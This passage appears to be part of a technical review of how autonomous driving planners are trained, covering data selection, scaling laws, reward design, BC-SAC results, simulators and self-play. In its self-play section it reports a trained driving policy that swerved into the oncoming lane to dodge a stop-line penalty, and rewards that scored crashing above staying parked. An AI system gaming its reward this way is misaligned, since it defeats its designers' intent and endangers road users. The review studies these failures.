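Ranking the same pool of demonstrations by estimated value gave markedly different orders for different planners, which is evidence against using a single score for all planners. Starting from real recordings, the team added synthetic demonstrations to one planner's training data. Adding the whole pool raised the planner's driving score on a standard test from 84.8 to 85.5, adding a random quarter raised it to 85.7, and adding the quarter with the highest estimated value raised it to 88.3. The drawback is that someone has to train and test the planner before choosing its data, which the zero-shot method avoids.

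Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, also choose data by its measured effect, but for groups of recordings. They divide the clips by city, for instance, and use small training runs to fit a curve for each group:

gain from n clips = a(1 − e^(−n/τ)).

Here *a* is the most the group can contribute, and τ sets how quickly the gain from adding clips shrinks. With *a* = 4 points and τ = 500 clips, the first 500 clips add about 2.5 points and the next 500 add 0.9. At each step the method takes a clip from the group with the largest predicted gain. It matched the performance of training on the full set with 42% fewer clips.

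Within each group, this method starts with the clips on which the planner already scores best, which is almost the reverse of prioritizing difficulty. PAD also gives more weight to demonstrations that reinforce what the planner does well. Both results are reasons not to assume that the hardest recordings are always the most instructive, but they don't refute the curricula paper, because the planners and tests are different. One of Dimlioglu and colleagues' two data pools also had fewer than 5,000 clips, and with so little data a planner may need ordinary examples more than hard ones.

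### How much data a planner needs

In the curricula paper's most surprising result, a planner trained on a random 10% of the recordings did as well as one trained on all of them. According to the abstract, simply adding data cannot make a planner robust in dangerous situations. Two and a half years later, Waymo wrote in *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that "data scaling is critical" for improving performance.

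The announcement summarizes a study by another Waymo team, without Whiteson. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to predict the movements of eight road users at once. They drew on 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of human driving, roughly fifty times the mileage behind the San Francisco planner. They describe the prediction loss for a model with N parameters and D training examples as

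L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. This formula suggests how both Waymo results can be true. More data shrinks only the last term. If a planner's limited size adds 0.20 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.02, then even an infinite archive can improve the loss by no more than 0.02. A larger model reduces the middle term, and more data then becomes worth having. Baniodeh and colleagues found that with ten times the computing power, the best use of it is a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

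The curricula team varied the data for only one planner design, and that planner could easily have been in the range where more recordings hardly help. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues found that a behavior-cloning policy's improvement leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. The random-10% result is therefore better read as a finding about the curricula team's planner than as a general limit on how much more data can help.

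Scaling also improved driving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the models to follow a route and let each drive for 30 seconds among a mix of replayed and reactive traffic. The number of failed scenarios fell steadily as training used more computing power. However, a scenario counted as failed if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the total could have fallen because larger models kept a more human pace, with little change in crashes. Waymo says in its announcement that the trend suggests real-world performance can be improved in the same way, which goes beyond what the simulator experiment tested.

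The study also did not compare the benefit of more data with that of better-chosen data. The team had already filtered its data for interesting and diverse examples, and they describe the effect of sampling harder scenes as an open question. They did find that observations of other road users can supply some of the extra data. A model learned about as much from ten miles of these observations as from two or three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver, although the same vehicles had recorded both.

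Outside Waymo, Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained planners on 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations for *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). The distance between planned and recorded paths followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of −0.188, so four times as much data cut the error by about 23%. They found no such law in closed-loop tests, where safety scores rose quickly at first and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, though these tests covered only 100 scenes.

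The same team then picked two rare kinds of maneuver that their planner did badly and quadrupled the number of examples of each, while keeping the training set the same size. The error on those maneuvers fell by 23–33%, at least as much as the planner gained on average from four times as much data of every kind. This took only hundreds or thousands of extra examples. The team again measured error as distance from the recorded path, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra examples would have prevented any crashes.

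## Adding reinforcement learning where imitation fails

Carefully selecting recordings gives a planner more practice at tight merges and crowded junctions, but it can't teach the planner how bad a crash is, because the recorded drivers almost never crashed. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues use a reward to supply this information. Whiteson was one of twelve authors from Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley.

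"Imitation Is Not Enough" argues that demonstrations and rewards complement each other. Demonstrations teach the policy unwritten driving conventions, so the reward only has to cover safety. The paper argues that a policy trained on rewards alone may be technically safe but would drive unnaturally and get stuck where progress depends on coordinating with other drivers.

### What goes wrong with driving rewards

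Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). In 13 of them, the car earned reward for habits such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes, rather than for results. These rewards speed up learning, but penalizing lane changes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

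The team also compared a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. For example, if a car earns 1 point for every 10 meters and loses 10 for a crash, crashing halfway through a one-kilometer trip earns 40 points, while staying parked earns none.

A finer version of this test asks how rare crashes must be before driving is worth more than staying parked. Suppose a one-kilometer trip earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 90 if it ends in a crash halfway. Nine successes then cancel one crash, so the reward favors driving for any policy that averages more than 9.5 kilometers per crash. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than the team's rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The strictest would accept a policy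 that crashes 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road standards.)

An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may learn never to move. This gives designers a reason to keep the penalty mild. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, which imitation can provide.

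### The BC-SAC objective

BC-SAC combines behavior cloning with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy π. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the car takes action *a* in state *s*. The actor's objective is

max over π: E[Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s))] over the policy's driving + λ E[log π(a | s)] over expert data.

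The Q term favors actions with high expected future reward, as estimated by the critic. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are. Including it keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. The last term is standard behavior cloning, weighted by λ. Both the critic and the demonstrations guide the policy in states similar to the recorded ones, but the reward dominates far from the recordings because there are no demonstrations to copy.

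The critic learns by moving its estimate for each step toward

r(s, a) + γ E[Q̄(s′, a′) − log π(a′ | s′)],

where r is the reward at that step, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and Q̄ is a copy of the critic that this step leaves unchanged. Repeating this update passes the penalty for a crash back to the actions that led to it. The discount γ is 0.92, which is low. If a simulated step lasts a fifteenth of a second, as in the recordings, a penalty one second away counts for 29% of its full value and a penalty two seconds away for 8%. Caution over longer distances would then have to come mostly from the demonstrations.

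The reward is the sum of two penalties:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0),

R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0.

Here *d* is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and *e* is how far the car is beyond the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. A car 0.4 meters from another vehicle gets a collision reward of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. If it is also 0.3 meters inside the road edge, *e* is −0.3 and the off-road reward is −0.7, for a total of −1.3. A car with at least a meter of room on every side gets 0.

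The most a trip can earn is 0, which is also what a parked car earns if it has enough room around it. A crash therefore never earns more than staying parked, but the reward gives the car no incentive to move. The cloning term has to provide that incentive, so the balance between safety and progress now depends largely on λ, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge they had to choose by heuristics. The one-meter margin is also a convention rather than a finding, and it penalizes a careful driver on a narrow street lined with parked cars. Still, in a smaller experiment, these graded penalties led to fewer failures than a flat penalty of 1 for each accident.

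### Results on hard and ordinary driving

The team trained its policies on San Francisco driving data from the same source as the MGAIL planner's, and used the difficulty score to select hard segments. Each test lasted ten seconds, during which other road users followed their recorded movements. A test counted as a failure if the car touched anything or left the road. The table gives failure rates averaged over three training runs for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. Progress is the distance the car drove along the route as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

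| Method | Hardest 1% (%) | Hardest 10% (%) | Hardest 50% (%) | Unbiased set (%) | Progress, unbiased set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The paper's main claim, more than 38% fewer failures, comes from the first column, where BC-SAC failed in 2.59% of segments and MGAIL in 4.21%. The test set for that column has about 1,200 segments, so the difference is about 20 failures per training run.

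On the unbiased set, BC-SAC failed more often than MGAIL, by 0.36 percentage points. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. But when the team trained on all the recordings instead of the hardest 10%, the gap widened to 0.87 points (3.35% against 2.48%), nearly three times that variation. With this training, both imitation methods did better on the unbiased set than on the hardest half, as expected, while both methods that used the reward did worse. The hard segments came from a different period than the unbiased set, so these comparisons are less exact, but all four methods were tested on the same sets. Most likely, the reward made hard driving safer but ordinary driving somewhat worse.

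BC-SAC covered only 87.6% of the human driver's distance, so some of its advantage in hard scenes may come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made the car travel much farther with little loss of safety, but a large one led to more failures.

### Failures caused by replay

To see what went wrong, the team sorted 80 failures from the hardest 1% and 10% into six types, 40 for each method.

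| Type of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something while passing | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Collided after running a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Collided after entering another lane badly | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by a road user replaying its log | 15 | 6 |

MGAIL typically failed by leaving slightly too little room to avoid a collision. In one example, it hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC left enough room. The reward directly penalizes leaving too little clearance.

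BC-SAC's most common failure was a collision with a vehicle that could not react. Excluding these collisions would strengthen the headline claim. If their share of each method's sampled failures held throughout the hardest 1%, the remaining failure rates would be about 1.6% for BC-SAC and 3.6% for MGAIL, a reduction of 55%. This estimate is rough because only 40 failures were sampled per method.

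The same explanation may apply to the unbiased result, since a slow car is easy to hit from behind, but this is a guess because none of the 80 failures came from that set. The car that gets hit can also be at fault. In another of the paper's examples, the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone slowed down inside a junction and was struck from behind. A real driver might have braked in time, but stopping there is still bad driving. Replay also doesn't explain the seven collisions after bad lane entries, compared with none for MGAIL.

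Adding the reward reduced failures in the scenes where planners are most likely to crash. On a set with the usual mix of scenes, where ordinary driving also affects the total number of crashes, imitation alone did at least as well. The experiment therefore does not show that adding the reward makes driving safer overall.

### Learning from the wrong traffic

Lu and colleagues propose reactive road users as a next step. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) show how this can backfire. Waymax is a simulator that researchers at Waymo and Google DeepMind built for public use. The team used it to train planners by reinforcement learning alone, with a penalty of 1 for colliding and 1 for leaving the road. Some planners trained among replayed traffic. Others trained among cars that followed their recorded paths but used the Intelligent Driver Model to brake for anything in front of them.

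The planner trained among braking cars collided in 6.5% of runs when tested among such cars and in 25.2% when tested in replayed traffic. The planner trained in replayed traffic collided in 4.9% of runs among braking cars and 8.7% in replay. Replay itself causes some collisions, but both planners faced the same replay, so the difference between 25.2% and 8.7% comes from training. The team believes that the first planner relied on other cars to brake. Since they always stopped for it, its training did little to teach it to avoid them.

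Replay may therefore have been better for training BC-SAC than for testing it. Replacing it would help only if the new road users fail to give way about as often as real drivers do, which is hard to simulate.

The Waymax planners also drove 1.8 to 2.2 times as far as the human driver, compared with 1.3 times for a cloned policy. In the BC-SAC experiments, a policy trained with reinforcement learning alone covered only 71% of the human's distance. Neither reward accounted for pace, which was too fast in the first case and too slow in the second.

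### Driving without demonstrations

These failures may have occurred only because the researchers used too little reinforcement learning. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used far more of it and no human driving data. They trained a policy by self-play in Gigaflow, a simulator they built. Copies of the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometers, about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one eight-processor machine.

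The resulting policy beat the best earlier results on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. In Waymax, with other cars that brake, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, or 0.4%, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five of these collisions. In Gigaflow, it averaged over 3 million kilometers between incidents, though all the other drivers there were copies of itself, set to put safety first.

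This is strong evidence that a planner can learn to avoid collisions without demonstrations, but weaker evidence that it can learn driving conventions without having them specified, because Gigaflow's reward covers lane position, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration as well as goals and collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* counts nine individually tuned terms in that reward. Gigaflow's designers therefore specified by hand some of what BC-SAC learns from recordings.

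In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a car. Their better policy collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios. They also inspected 110 red-light violations in another simulator. Most came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation, but in 16% the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. This avoided the penalty, which applied only to crossing that line.

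The policy had no reward for yielding, so it often didn't yield as a human driver would. When two cars approached a junction, the one on the main road gave way to the one on the side road in 59% of cases. They didn't crash, because the copies of the policy had settled on their own convention, but human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait. The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at crosswalks. The team's networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving, which may account for part of the shortfall. But the team also reports having no general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded, which makes yielding hard to reward and is a reason to learn it from people.

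A small amount of human data may be enough to make self-play policies drive more like people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that adding 30 minutes of recorded driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions among replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%, but departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The method first trains a cloned policy on the recordings, then penalizes the self-play policy for differing from it. Unlike BC-SAC's cloning term, this penalty applies in whatever states the self-play policy reaches, although the cloned policy is unreliable in states far from its training data.

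In these results, reinforcement learning provides most of the training and imitation a small correction, the reverse of BC-SAC. There is still a case for combining the two, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues themselves suggest adding imitation to self-play, citing the BC-SAC paper as an example.

### Fine-tuning in 2026

Many recent planners drive from camera images. Training them with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to draw every frame, so researchers train the planner by imitation first and then use reinforcement learning to correct it. *DriveZero* (2026) lists BC-SAC among the earlier work in this area.

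Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, froze a planner trained by imitation and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the planner's path and speed. On 36 simulated routes of one to two kilometers, the original planner never finished without a failure, while the corrected planner succeeded on 25% after training on 100 million samples. When trained on 10 million samples with smaller batches, the corrected planner scored lower than the original.

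On a second benchmark with much shorter routes, the gain nearly disappeared, with success rising only from 67.3% to 68.2% for planners built on the same language model. Individual skills changed more. Giving way improved from 53.3% to 69.0%, but handling traffic signs fell from 82.5% to 67.9%, even though the reward penalized running stop signs and red lights. An explicit penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner keeps what it learned from demonstrations.

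*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the image rendering. A teacher is first trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that represents traffic as boxes on a map. The camera-based planner then drives in a realistic simulator, and the teacher demonstrates what to do next at each state the planner reaches. This is a form of DAgger in which the trained teacher serves as the expert. In a controlled comparison, the method matched direct reinforcement learning using about a thousandth of the simulator interactions, and stayed closer to human driving.

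The overall score of one planner, TransFuser, rose from 26.5% to 41.8%, but its at-fault collisions also rose, from 10.2% to 23.4%. The collision figure deserves more attention than the score because a driving system's errors can kill people. Further cloning on the same scenes raised collisions even more, to 26.0%, so the artificial teacher was not the only cause of the increase. A second planner improved on both measures.

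Two other reports describe limits that BC-SAC also faced. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that informative events are rare, which constrains reinforcement learning. The same problem led Lu and colleagues to train on difficult segments. *AXE* (2026) penalizes its planner for departing from the policy it learned by imitation, but warns that the planner can run red lights because its training labels leave out the state of the lights.

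All of these results come from simulation, and Waymo's criticism of replayed traffic applies to the BC-SAC experiments too. Neither the results nor the company's remarks on replayed traffic and data scaling show that Waymo uses BC-SAC, or any other method from these papers, to train the driver in its cars.
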